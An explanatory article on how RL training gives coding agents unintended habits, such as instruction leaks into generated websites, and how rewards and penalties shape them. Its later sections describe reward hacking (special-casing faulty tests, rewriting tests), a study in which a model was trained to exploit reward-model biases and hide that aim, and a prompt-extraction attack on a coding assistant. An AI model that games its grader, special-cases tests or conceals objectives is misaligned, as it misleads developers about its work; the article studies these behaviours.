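# Unrewarded habits in coding agents and how targeted penalties correct them

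## What does a coding agent's training score, and what does it leave out?

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits software by calling tools in a loop. It opens and changes files, runs commands and reads the output, repeating these steps until it returns a result. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and working environment. Widely used coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the Cursor code editor.

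Coding agents can pick up habits such as writing long notes to themselves in code comments, repeating the same odd metaphor, or copying their own instructions into the text of a website. Such a habit is *unrewarded behaviour* if the developers didn't intend any part of the training reward to encourage it, even if the reward did so by accident. One remedy is a *targeted penalty*, a deduction from the reward whenever a detector finds one specified habit.

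### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing and code. This gives it a broad knowledge of programming but doesn't yet make it useful as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate chosen example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

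The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Cursor trained a commercial coding agent. Cursor continued pretraining an existing model, Kimi K2.5, on data that was mostly code. It then ran a short SFT phase on coding tasks, followed by large-scale RL in the same harness that customers use. During training, Cursor also ran a shadow copy of its production backend so that the tools would behave as they do in the product.

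In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small, seven-billion-parameter model to build multi-page websites and measured the effect of each training stage. Before training, 31% of its sites rendered without errors. SFT on 600 examples written by GPT-4.1 left that figure at 31%, and RL without SFT lowered it to 27%, but SFT followed by RL raised it to 96%. The share of sites that passed interactive checks, such as working buttons and forms, rose from under 2% to 29%. So when a model has a decent starting point, RL can greatly improve what the reward measures.

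Training data can be selected for measurable qualities even before RL. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for web-development data that renders each candidate page in a browser. A vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) evaluates the screenshots, and then an automated routine clicks buttons and fills in forms while the model compares the page before and after. A page that looks good and has working buttons would probably pass even if its wording were strange.

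### How a rollout gets its reward

A *rollout* is one attempt at a training task, from the request to the final result. The *reward* is the number that training assigns to the rollout, and the *grader* produces that number. A grader can be a set of tests, a fixed rule, a trained reward model or another language model. Many rewards for coding agents combine several of these.

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, since some tasks are easier than others. Developers therefore run the model several times on the same task and compare the results. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, used eight rollouts per task for their website-building agent, and Jiang and colleagues used sixteen. In the simplest version, each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average:

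$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose four rollouts earn 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.6, so the advantages are −0.6, +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3. Training makes the text of the last three more likely and the text of the first less likely. The 0.7 rollout is reinforced, although it was the worst of the three that worked, because the crashed rollout's 0 pulled the average below 0.7.

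A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which can matter a lot for small habits. In the group above, the division turns the best rollout's +0.3 into about +0.85. In a group where all four rollouts solve the task and the rewards are 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the best rollout leads by only 0.01, perhaps because of some detail of style. After the division, its advantage is about +1.73, twice that of the best rollout in the first group. Cursor dropped the division for this reason. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* warns that it massively upweights small differences in behaviour when every rollout in a group is equally correct.

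If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds almost nothing to the update, no matter how many of its rollouts were wrong. Likewise, if every rollout in a group shares a habit, a grader that penalizes the habit lowers all their rewards equally, and subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty.

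The advantage also applies to far more text than the part responsible for it. Cursor applies the final reward to all the tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) in a rollout, so an odd remark in the footer of a good page is reinforced as much as the code that made the page good. Over many rollouts this should roughly even out, provided the remark appears as often in bad pages as in good ones. Dou and colleagues give more of the credit to the stretches of a rollout in which the page gained required content. But they measure that progress with the same checklist, and the remark still receives the same credit as the rest of its stretch.

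### A bakery website

Some training tasks start from a written description, such as a request for a bakery website with a menu, opening hours and an order form. For these tasks, the *WebCoder* reward first checks that the project builds, its entry point resolves, and the page renders in a browser. If any check fails, the reward is zero. A page that passes all three gets a score between 0 and 1, with 0.1 deducted if the agent ran out of time.

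| Part of the score | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Required sections and number of items | Keywords and counts in the served page | 0.600 |
| Design quality | Model's grade of a screenshot | 0.152 |
| Content quality | Model's grade of a screenshot | 0.104 |
| Functionality, from visual cues | Model's grade of a screenshot | 0.072 |
| Render health | Model's grade of a screenshot | 0.072 |

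Other rewards add tests of behaviour. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to click, type and drag through the finished page. Its reward combines the share of tests passed with a screenshot score. For the bakery, one test might order two loaves and check that a confirmation appears.

Two bakery pages might be identical except that one has the heading "Our menu" and the other has "Menu section with six items, as requested". The second heading is an instruction leak, meaning text about the agent's task that appears in the product meant for end users. Both headings contain the keyword "menu", so the largest part of the score is the same for both. The content-quality grade could reflect the difference. It has five levels, and a drop of one level would lower the score by 0.25 × 0.104, or 0.026. That is a third of 0.078, the typical spread between rollouts on the same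 task that Dou and colleagues found across 220 groups from the first stage of training, so the deduction would be large enough to matter. But it would apply only if the heading was legible in a screenshot and the grading model treated it as a fault.

Code comments and tone affect the reward even less. Comments in the source files don't appear on the rendered page. The program that computes the reward uses only evidence from the running application and ignores the agent's conversation and any claims it makes about its work. This is a sensible protection against agents that exaggerate poor results, but it also means an agent can be curt, gushing or long-winded in its messages without lowering its reward.

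The reward in *WebGen-R1* leans more heavily on appearance. A site that builds can earn up to 5 points for its screenshots, 0.1 for running without errors and 0.1 if the model put its reasoning inside the required tags. The grading model is instructed to judge successful rendering, content relevance, layout harmony, and modernness and beauty. None of these criteria covers whether the words on the page address a visitor. Jiang and colleagues also had three front-end developers rate 101 sites for functionality and visual appeal, and found a correlation of 0.76 between the reward and those ratings. That is decent evidence that the reward tracks those two qualities, but the developers did not rate wording, so it is little evidence about whether the reward tracks that.

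Cost is one reason for omissions. Jiang and colleagues considered having an agent explore every site during training but rejected the idea as too expensive and too noisy. Coverage also varies by project. The grader in *ReLook* (2025) receives the generated code along with the screenshots, so it could at least take comments into account. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark for finished models rather than a training reward, includes "content alignment" among its 24 metrics. Commercial developers also aim for more than working code. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes training the coding model GPT-5-Codex to write code that mirrors human style, and Cursor uses auxiliary rewards, extra terms for style and conduct. Many different formulas could serve aims like these, and each would have its own gaps.

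### Three kinds of unrewarded behaviour

Unrewarded behaviours fall into three kinds, depending on how the reward bears on them.

Some habits have no effect on the score. The comments in the bakery's source code are an example, at least under a reward like the one in *WebCoder*. Training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage them, so the model tends to keep the style it learned in pretraining and SFT.

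Other habits earn reward by accident in one setting and then appear in another, an effect known as *transfer*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a clear case. When the company trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, the reward for that personality favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI's staff later noticed these mentions in Codex, the company's coding agent.

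Other habits earn reward because of a gap in the scoring. Earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, distinguishes two routes to it. A model can exploit a flawed reward signal, as when a cleaning robot that must minimise visible clutter hides things in the wrong cupboards. It can also break a constraint of the training environment that the developers took for granted. For coding agents, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) mentions rewriting the tests. It also counts milder exploits as reward hacking, such as padding and formatting that a grader favours.

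The *WebCoder* grading model scores functionality from a screenshot without pressing any buttons, so a bakery's order form can earn those points by looking good, even if it isn't connected to anything. Tsai and colleagues saw a similar problem when they varied their own reward. Training on visual scores alone made the pages look better but didn't ensure that they worked, while training on interaction tests alone tended to produce functional but minimal pages.

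It is often hard to tell whether the reward encouraged a habit or ignored it, even from the developer's own account. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions that during RL the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, but it doesn't give the cause. Perhaps the habit arose without affecting the reward. However, Cursor also penalized length, using a weighted sum that counted thinking tokens separately from the tokens in tool calls, which include the text the model writes to files. If the penalty was heavier for thinking tokens, moving the reasoning into comments would have reduced it, and the habit would be a mild case of reward hacking.

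Explaining a habit is even harder for outsiders. To trace the goblins, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs on the same task that did not, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The Nerdy reward favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A customer can't see the rollouts or the reward signals, and so can establish only that the habit exists and how often it occurs. Any of the three explanations may fit.

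### Lack of skill and faulty software

Much bad output comes from a lack of skill rather than from habit. Tsai and colleagues tested eight commercial models on ordinary web interfaces. The best of them, the now superseded Claude Sonnet 4, produced code that failed to build in 30% of cases and passed all its interaction tests in only 35%. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user asks for a site over several turns, found that models often overwrote features they had built earlier. A reward that covers builds and tests already counts against these failures, which persist because the model can't yet do better.

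Repeated sampling gives a rough way to tell a habit from a lack of skill. If a model writes some pages with the odd remark and some without it, it is able to leave the remark out, and RL can reinforce the clean pages. If the model lacks the skill, RL may have nothing better to reinforce. In controlled experiments, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that RL with sparse rewards could not teach a behaviour that the starting model never sampled, although a dense and accurate reward could.

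Faults in the surrounding software can look much like a habit. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a server misconfiguration in August 2025 that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A user could easily have taken this for a quirk of training. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a bug in the harness. A change meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, kept clearing it on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

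## What happens when an agent's instructions leak into the product it builds?

A request for a website usually mixes text that should appear on the site with instructions for building it. In an instruction leak, the agent puts the building instructions on the site where visitors can read them. The page still works, so tests of its buttons and forms pass. The client may also overlook the leaked text, because they wrote the request and know what the text refers to.

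In some leaks, the agent repeats the brief in the product's text. For example, a client asks for a file converter that runs in the browser, without a server, and the agent turns that technical decision into page copy by putting "All files are processed locally" under the title.

Others describe the app's own features or styling. A photo editor might display "Use the sliders to adjust brightness and contrast" above two sliders labelled Brightness and Contrast. A hairdresser's page might have the subtitle "A clean, minimal interface with generous spacing", which would make sense in a designer's notes but doesn't help someone book a haircut.

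The oddest leaks make sense only to someone who read the chat. In *10 tells of a slop ui*, Desai (2026) describes asking an agent for a blog and mentioning wanting to write in the text editor Neovim and never touch HTML. The agent added "Built with Hugo. Written from Neovim" to the site. (Hugo is a program that turns plain text files into web pages.) Desai points out that readers don't care about these details.

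In security, a "prompt leak" usually means an attack in which someone tricks a chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer placed before the user's request. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt* recounts how Marvin von Hagen did this to a coding assistant by posing as an OpenAI developer. In an instruction leak, nobody is trying to extract anything, and the text often comes from the client's own request. The leak could still be damaging if the brief mentioned something private, such as an unannounced product.

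### A page for merging receipts

Suppose an accounting firm gives an agent this brief: "Build a page where our clients can merge their receipts into one PDF. Run it entirely in the browser, no server. Limit it to 20 files. Calm and uncluttered, in our green. Many of our clients are over 70, so keep it simple." The first version includes a button for exporting to Excel, and the firm asks the agent to remove it. The finished page might contain these lines:

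| Line on the page | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Merge your receipts into one PDF" | Content | Tells visitors what the page is for |
| "Add up to 20 files" | Useful notice | Visitors need to know the limit |
| "Drag receipts to change their order" | Useful notice | Nothing else on the page shows that dragging works |
| "Merging file 3 of 12" | Useful notice | Shows that the page is working |
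| "Your receipts stay on this computer" | Borderline | Repeats a technical instruction, but visitors may want to know |
| "Click Merge to merge your files" | Leak | Explains a button that already has a clear label |
| "A calm, uncluttered workspace in our signature green" | Leak | Repeats the design instructions |
| "Designed for clients over 70" | Leak | Gives the firm's private reason for a design choice |
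| "PDF only, no Excel export" | Leak | Only someone who read the chat would expect an Excel export |

The 20-file limit comes almost word for word from the brief, but it belongs on the page, so overlap with the brief isn't enough to make a line a leak. A better test is whether a visitor who had never seen the brief would miss the line if it were removed.

"Click Merge to merge your files" fails that test, although the brief contains nothing like it. The agent may have been responding to the request for simplicity, or it may explain buttons on every page it builds, in which case the line is clutter but didn't leak from the brief. The page alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

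The privacy notice is harder to judge. Receipts can show home addresses and parts of card numbers, so the firm's clients have a good reason to ask where their files go. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Wenn die Oberfläche nach KI aussieht*, a German guide to reviewing AI-built interfaces, gives nearly the same sentence as a typical leak when it appears on a company's internal tool. The staff who use such a tool probably weren't wondering. Even where a notice is useful, "Your receipts stay on this computer" suits visitors better than "Client-side processing, no backend", which addresses the firm's concerns. The notice will also mislead visitors about their privacy if the firm later adds an upload button and nobody edits the line.

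### Reports from OpenAI and from users

The most direct acknowledgement of this problem from a developer is in *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* (Fioca, Gillespie and colleagues, March 2026), OpenAI's advice on web design with the model. It includes a "skill", a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. One of the skill's rules is "do not include prompt language or design commentary into the UI", which covers both the repeated brief and the subtitle about generous spacing.

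OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions*, written for the later GPT-5.5, contain a much broader rule. They tell the model not to use visible text in an app to describe its features, functionality, keyboard shortcuts, styling or visual elements, or to explain how to use it. OpenAI offers the instructions as a way to avoid common defaults of generated interfaces, which suggests that its staff had seen many apps that described themselves. The rule is good evidence that the model over-explained its interfaces, but weaker evidence that it was copying from briefs, because it doesn't mention the prompt as the source of such text.

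Taken literally, the GPT-5.5 rule would also remove "Drag receipts to change their order" from the accountants' page, and probably the privacy notice. The agent could move some explanations into tooltips, since the same instructions call for tooltips on unfamiliar icons. The earlier skill was more permissive about working tools such as dashboards, where Fioca and colleagues want supporting text to explain things like scope and behaviour in one sentence.

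OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guidance for its current models, replaces the ban with a test of usefulness. Text should stay if it gives users information they need, helps them navigate or act, or was explicitly requested. The agent should remove explanatory copy that "merely restates what the surrounding interface already makes clear", but keep necessary labels, instructions and status messages. This test fits the accountants' page much better. The line about dragging and the progress message can stay, while the line about the Merge button goes. The privacy notice can stay if clients need it or the firm asked for it.

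OpenAI says its example prompts for GPT-6.2 respond to behaviours it has seen in these models, so superfluous copy has apparently persisted through several releases. It's hard to tell how much of that copy is leakage, because the rule also covers decorative numbering, filler badges and redundant headings. OpenAI doesn't explain why it dropped the stricter wording. The ban may have removed text that people needed, or newer models may need less restraint.

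Users have described the same habit independently. Desai's catalogue, from September 2026, is especially useful because its Neovim example includes both the remark and the line it produced. Another example is weaker because it relies on inference. A college app opens with the slogan "One campus. One app.", and Desai infers that a manager had asked for three apps to become one. That may be right, but a human marketing team could easily have written the same slogan. maceybaker's *de-llm-ui*, a set of review instructions for agents, lists copy that seems to lack context, "as if it was taken directly from a user's prompt". A reviewer who follows this advice has the same problem as Desai, since they are judging how the text feels without checking the prompt.

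In December 2026 birep's *LLM UI Smells*, a checklist of faults in AI-built interfaces, reached almost 900 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Cornelißen, who names Taylor Finley as the list's author, reports that it attributes superfluous interface elements partly to the brief leaking into the page. One of Cornelißen's own examples is a button with the same name as a database field. That is a slightly different leak, since the words come from the code and the client may never have seen them. The checklist covers everything from purple gradients to emoji, so its popularity is weak evidence of how common leaks are.

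No published study appears to have measured how often agents leak instructions into websites or apps, but habits of this sort can be measured. In *Nobody asked for it*, Schipper (2026) gave 23 models the same three programming tasks, across 266 runs in five harnesses, and looked for things the agents added without being asked. In 69 of 83 API runs (83%), the agent added a createdAt field, which records when an entry was made. Two of the newest GPT models kept to the data model in the prompt, so an average over all models would have hidden a large difference between them.

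This rate covers unrequested database fields rather than leaks, but a similar design would work for measuring leaks. An experimenter could put a remark about Neovim into a brief, have each model build the site many times, and count the pages that mention Neovim. A second set of runs without the remark would show how often Neovim appears anyway. Counting every type of leak would take more effort, because someone who hadn't seen the brief would have to read each page and mark the lines that made no sense.

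### Why the text ends up on the page

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates the cause of instruction leaks. At least three explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

#### The model writes from everything in its context

A language model writes a page one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text that came before it:

$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})$$

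Here $y$ is the text of the page, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part already written. The context $c$ includes the system prompt, the brief, later messages, the agent's own plans and any files it has read. A word in $c$ is often more likely to appear in $y$, which is part of how the agent can follow a brief. The formula doesn't mark which parts of $c$ should not appear on the page, so the model has to learn that distinction in training.

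The formula describes how these models work, so context clearly influences the page. That influence may not be enough to explain leaks, since the same agent keeps most of the brief off the page, but this hasn't been tested.

Leaks may happen when the agent has little else to write about. A brief may contain a dozen instructions and hardly any copy, but a typical layout has room for a subtitle and a few captions. The agent may fill that space with the instructions because they are the most specific material it has. Fioca and colleagues recommend giving the model real copy and product context so that it doesn't fall back on generic placeholders. If leaks do come from a lack of material, supplying copy should reduce them too.

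The harness can also add design language to the context. Nielsen, in *You Might Debate It — If You Could See It*, notes that Codex has built-in design guidelines that users don't normally see. If one of them leaked into the product, the client would find nothing in the brief to explain it. The skill for GPT-5.4 also has the agent write a "visual thesis" about mood, material and energy before it starts building. The thesis adds to the context the kind of commentary that the skill bans from the page.

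Some self-describing text probably comes from the model's training data rather than the brief. Fioca and colleagues write that models often fall back on frequent patterns from their training data when a prompt leaves details open. Cornelißen reports a similar claim from Finley's checklist, which points to thousands of website templates and tutorial pages. A template may well advertise its own "clean, modern layout" to developers deciding whether to use it, and an agent that had learned from such pages could print the phrase even if the brief didn't prompt it. To separate the two sources, an experimenter would have to run the same brief with and without the phrase.

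#### The agent has two audiences

During a single rollout, the agent writes messages to the client and a page for the client's customers. The sentence "It runs entirely in the browser, as you asked" is helpful in a message, but putting it on the page leaks the client's instructions into the product. The agent may know what each reader needs and still lose track of which one it is addressing.

OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 warns of a closely related mistake. On long tasks, the final answer may include shorthand that the model picked up from other agents or used in its own reasoning. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to write the answer, and anything else people will read, from scratch for the intended reader. A separate prompt for drafting messages and documents adds that outside readers probably lack the user's context. Confusion between audiences is therefore a credible cause of leaks,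 but the guidance reports no experiment on websites.

If this explanation is right, leaks should mostly read like reports to the client. They should also become rarer when the brief names the page's readers, or when the harness gives the agent a separate place to describe its work. If the context alone causes the leaks, phrases from files and tool outputs should also leak, including ones no client would want to hear about. The database field on Cornelißen's button would be an example, though it is an illustration rather than a recorded case.

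#### A grader may reward visible compliance

A grader that sees the brief has to decide whether the page satisfies it, but a screenshot of the accountants' page can't show whether the tool runs without a server. If the page says that processing is local, the grader might accept that as evidence, and the reward would then unintentionally favour the leak.

Even a small effect could matter, because GRPO magnifies small differences between otherwise equal rollouts. Suppose two of eight rollouts gained one level of content quality in the *WebCoder* reward by printing the line. Each would have an advantage of +0.0195 before GRPO's division and about +1.73 after it.

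These numbers assume that the grader scores the page higher for the line. A model judging content quality could just as well score it lower, and then training would discourage the leak. The published evidence doesn't show which is more common. The closest claim, which Cornelißen attributes to Finley's checklist, is that people who rate outputs quickly prefer elaborate results to restrained ones. That claim is about showy design, and the checklist lists leaks as a separate cause.

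Anyone with access to such a grader could easily test part of this explanation by adding a line to each of a set of finished pages that restates an invisible requirement, then comparing the scores before and after. Higher scores would show that the incentive exists. Showing that it teaches the habit would require a further experiment, such as training one model with a grader that is given the brief and another with a grader that isn't, then counting leaks in both.

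Desai's Neovim example fits all three explanations, so it can't distinguish between them. The word "Neovim" was in the context, and "Built with Hugo" sounds like a progress report addressed to Desai. In that line, the agent also advertises that it met Desai's request never to have to write HTML, which no screenshot could confirm.

### Attempts at correction

OpenAI's published remedies for leaked or superfluous copy are written instructions that developers can paste into a prompt or install as a skill. None of the three sets of guidance describes a change to the training reward aimed at this habit. There appears to be no first-hand account from any developer of correcting instruction leaks with a targeted penalty or any other term in the reward. OpenAI did remove a reward signal and filter its training data to reduce a different habit, the goblin metaphors.

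Developers may have penalized leaks without saying so. The gentler wording for GPT-6.2 is consistent with that, but equally consistent with a simple rewrite of the advice. Such a penalty would require a detector that can tell useful interface text, such as "Add up to 20 files", from a leaked instruction, such as "PDF only, no Excel export", when both come from the client's instructions.

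## How does a model acquire a habit that nobody meant to reward?

A model can pick up a habit from text it learned to imitate before RL begins. During RL, a habit can also spread because it tends to accompany success, because it was useful in another kind of task, or because the scoring has a gap. These routes can combine. For example, an agent might learn from chat data to describe its own work, and a grader that gives higher scores for visible compliance might then reinforce the descriptions.

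### Inheritance from imitated text

Before RL begins, a model already has some probability of showing most of its later habits. Some come from pretraining, possibly including the template phrases on websites the model generates. Others come from SFT, which often uses example answers written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Training on those answers passes on the habits of the model that wrote them, along with its skills.

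The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, the company behind this coding and agent model, generated conversations between a model and simulated users for SFT. Reflection then removed conversations in which the responses leaked instructions from the system or developer prompt when nothing in the user's messages called for it. So generated training data can contain instruction leaks, and a developer who doesn't look for them may teach the next model to produce them. These leaks were in conversations, though, and it's unclear how much they would affect the text of a website.

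Filtering out bad examples may not be enough. In 2025, researchers tried to train a reward hacker on data that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three integers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The only way to pass such a test is to special-case that input and return the wrong answer for it.

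Researchers used a system prompt to instruct a model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it special-cased them 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest solutions, using a language model as judge and then checking by hand, which left 146 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the hack-encouraging prompt made it hack more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Hacking decreased when they kept the prompt in place during training.

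The habit probably came from the reasoning that accompanied each honest answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In the smallest-integer problem, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty test before it wrote correct code. The original prompt gave the model a reason to think about the tests so much, but the prompt was absent during training, so the model learned to think this way by default.

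One reader of the write-up suspected that the judge had let some hacks through. The researchers replied that they had found and removed two or three by hand, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suggested that the filter had mostly removed problems that invite hacking, leaving examples where the model could do no more than talk about a hack. Sampling ten answers per problem should reduce this bias, since even a problem that invites hacking will often yield an honest answer.

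There was also an objection to the most striking comparison, in which training on honest examples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training on nothing but hacks with the prompt. The model trained only on hacks had learned to hack when told to, so it is a poor benchmark for hacking without encouragement. Several readers wanted to see a model trained on the answers alone, to test whether the reasoning was responsible, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable.

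The effect also depends on the starting model. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But in every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains reward hacking in commercial models. Even so, filtering imitation data by its results may not be enough. A developer could remove every leaky page and still keep a lot of reasoning about how to show the client that the page meets the brief.

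### Habits that accompany success

RL can reinforce a habit that has no effect on the score, as long as the habit appears more often in successful rollouts. Suppose an agent writes long code comments mainly when it is working carefully. Careful rollouts succeed more often, so rollouts with long comments earn above-average reward even if the comments don't affect the score. Comparing rollouts within a group from the same task prevents some of this, because a habit isn't reinforced merely for being more common on easy tasks.

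A simplified model shows how this advantage can accumulate. Let $p_t$ be the share of rollouts that show the habit at training step $t$. Each step multiplies the odds of the habit by a constant factor:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\, e^{\eta\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average reward of rollouts with the habit minus the average reward of rollouts without it, and $\eta$ is how strongly each step responds to that difference.

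If 5% of rollouts show the habit at the start, its odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. With $\eta\Delta = 0.1$, each step raises the odds by about 10.5%. Over 50 steps the odds grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and reach 7.8, which means 89% of rollouts show the habit. With a tenth of the advantage, the same rise would take 500 steps. If rollouts with the habit receive less reward than the others, $\Delta$ is negative and the habit declines, which is the purpose of a targeted penalty.

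The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a similar equation, inspired by population genetics, in which rare habits grow more slowly. Suppose the rewards of rollouts with the habit are $g$ standard deviations above those of the other rollouts in their group. Since the group's average includes both kinds, the rollouts with the habit have an average advantage of $g(1-p)$ and the others have $-gp$. Each kind of rollout pushes the model towards itself in proportion to its advantage and to how common it is. The log-odds of the habit, $L$, therefore change at this rate:

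$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ depends on the training recipe.

The factor $p(1-p)$ reflects how often training compares rollouts with and without the habit. If 5% of rollouts show the habit and each group has eight rollouts, about two thirds of the groups contain no example of it. Those groups can't directly reinforce the habit, even if it would have scored well. The table shows the effect on a habit that starts at 5%, with constants chosen so that both models move at the same speed when half of the rollouts show it.

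| Training steps | Simplified model | Equation with the factor $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 25 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 89% | 25% |
| 75 | 99% | 76% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 91% |

In the Beam equation, a habit's starting frequency affects how fast it grows. If two habits have the same advantage but one begins at 20% and the other at 5%, the log-odds of the more common habit initially rise more than three times as fast. The research group Geodesic discusses such "rich-get-richer dynamics" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. If a grader rewards two turns of phrase equally, the one that the model used more often before RL will probably become the habit.

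According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection tested whether it could forecast habits this way by measuring $p$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups of rollouts before RL and taking $\kappa\eta$ from a single completed run. It then used the equation to predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes against habits such as unnecessary markdown formatting.

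A larger test covered a companion equation, which predicts how much the reward itself will rise. Across 318 training runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best the model could do in repeated attempts. This is good evidence for the general approach, but it doesn't establish that the growth curve for any particular habit is accurate, because the test concerned gains in reward.

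Both models of drift treat the advantage as constant, but it can change as the coding agent improves. Long comments might accompany careful work early in training, but once every rollout is careful, their advantage would fall to zero. The comments would then stay at whatever frequency they had reached, because nothing would push them back down. Both models also leave out any extra term that keeps the agent close to its starting point, as well as chance, which can favour a useless habit for a while if the batches are small.

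Neither model can explain how a new habit first appears, because if $p$ is zero, it stays at zero. Reflection faced this problem when it wanted Beam to decline factual questions it couldn't answer. The starting model rarely declined, so before RL could reinforce the behaviour, Reflection had to use SFT on a set of examples in which about two thirds of the answers were abstentions.

A developer can use these equations without knowing why a habit's rollouts earn more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that question. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The simplified model combines all these pressures into one number, $\Delta$. Van der Weij and colleagues want to identify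 which pressures produce an unwanted trait so that developers can correct the cause. They also tested the framework in real RL pipelines. Most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative, and the researchers hope that measurements will make these arguments testable.

### Transfer from one setting to another

The equations above treat each habit separately, but a model uses the same weights for every task. Training that encourages a habit in one setting can therefore make it more common in others.

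The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes such a habit in one of the two specialised models that Beam later learned from. Reflection's training for that model included tasks in which an agent helped a simulated user, for example as a customer-service assistant. Some users left out necessary information at the start, so the agent had to ask for it. After this training, the model began to ask needless follow-up and clarifying questions in other conversations, and Reflection then penalized them. OpenAI's goblin metaphors also spread beyond the optional personality whose reward had favoured them. In Reflection's case, though, asking for missing information was useful, and the developers had intended to teach it.

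A model might also carry over something broader than a single habit. In a 2025 Anthropic study of hidden objectives, Marks and colleagues tried to produce this deliberately. They trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this aim, and held out the other five to see whether the behaviour would spread to them.

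Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. After training it on the same documents, they sampled several answers to each chat prompt and scored every answer by how many applicable biases it exploited. They paired the two highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the two lowest-scoring ones, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

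This stage covered 46 biases. The researchers removed every example in which any of the five held-out biases appeared or could have applied. They handled the remaining bias, against answers that acknowledge flaws in a model's training, in a separate stage that taught the model to hide its objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the model on 100 prompts they generated for each of ten biases, five from the training set and the five held out. DPO made the model exploit both sets more. The model had read about the held-out biases, but it had never been rewarded for exploiting them at this stage. When the researchers used SFT on the high-scoring answers, the behaviour didn't spread to the held-out biases. So the training method can affect whether a model learns separate tricks or a more general tendency.

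There is some evidence that different habits share a mechanism inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can sometimes interpret. They found one feature that was active when the model recommended films, used needless decimal places, or quoted the populations of countries in brackets. However, in the original Llama model, the same feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical content, so its meaning is uncertain.

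This experiment gave the model a detailed account of what graders supposedly reward. Ordinary RL doesn't do that, but it might still teach reward-seeking, a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. A model that learned this strategy could adopt a habit that a grader seemed likely to reward before the habit had earned any reward.

Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The odds model helps explain why. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps divided equally among ten kinds of task, with $\eta\Delta = 0.01$. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets 100 useful steps, which raise it from 5% to 12.5% of rollouts on that task. A strategy that helps with all ten gets 1,000 useful steps and could rise from 0.1% to 96%.

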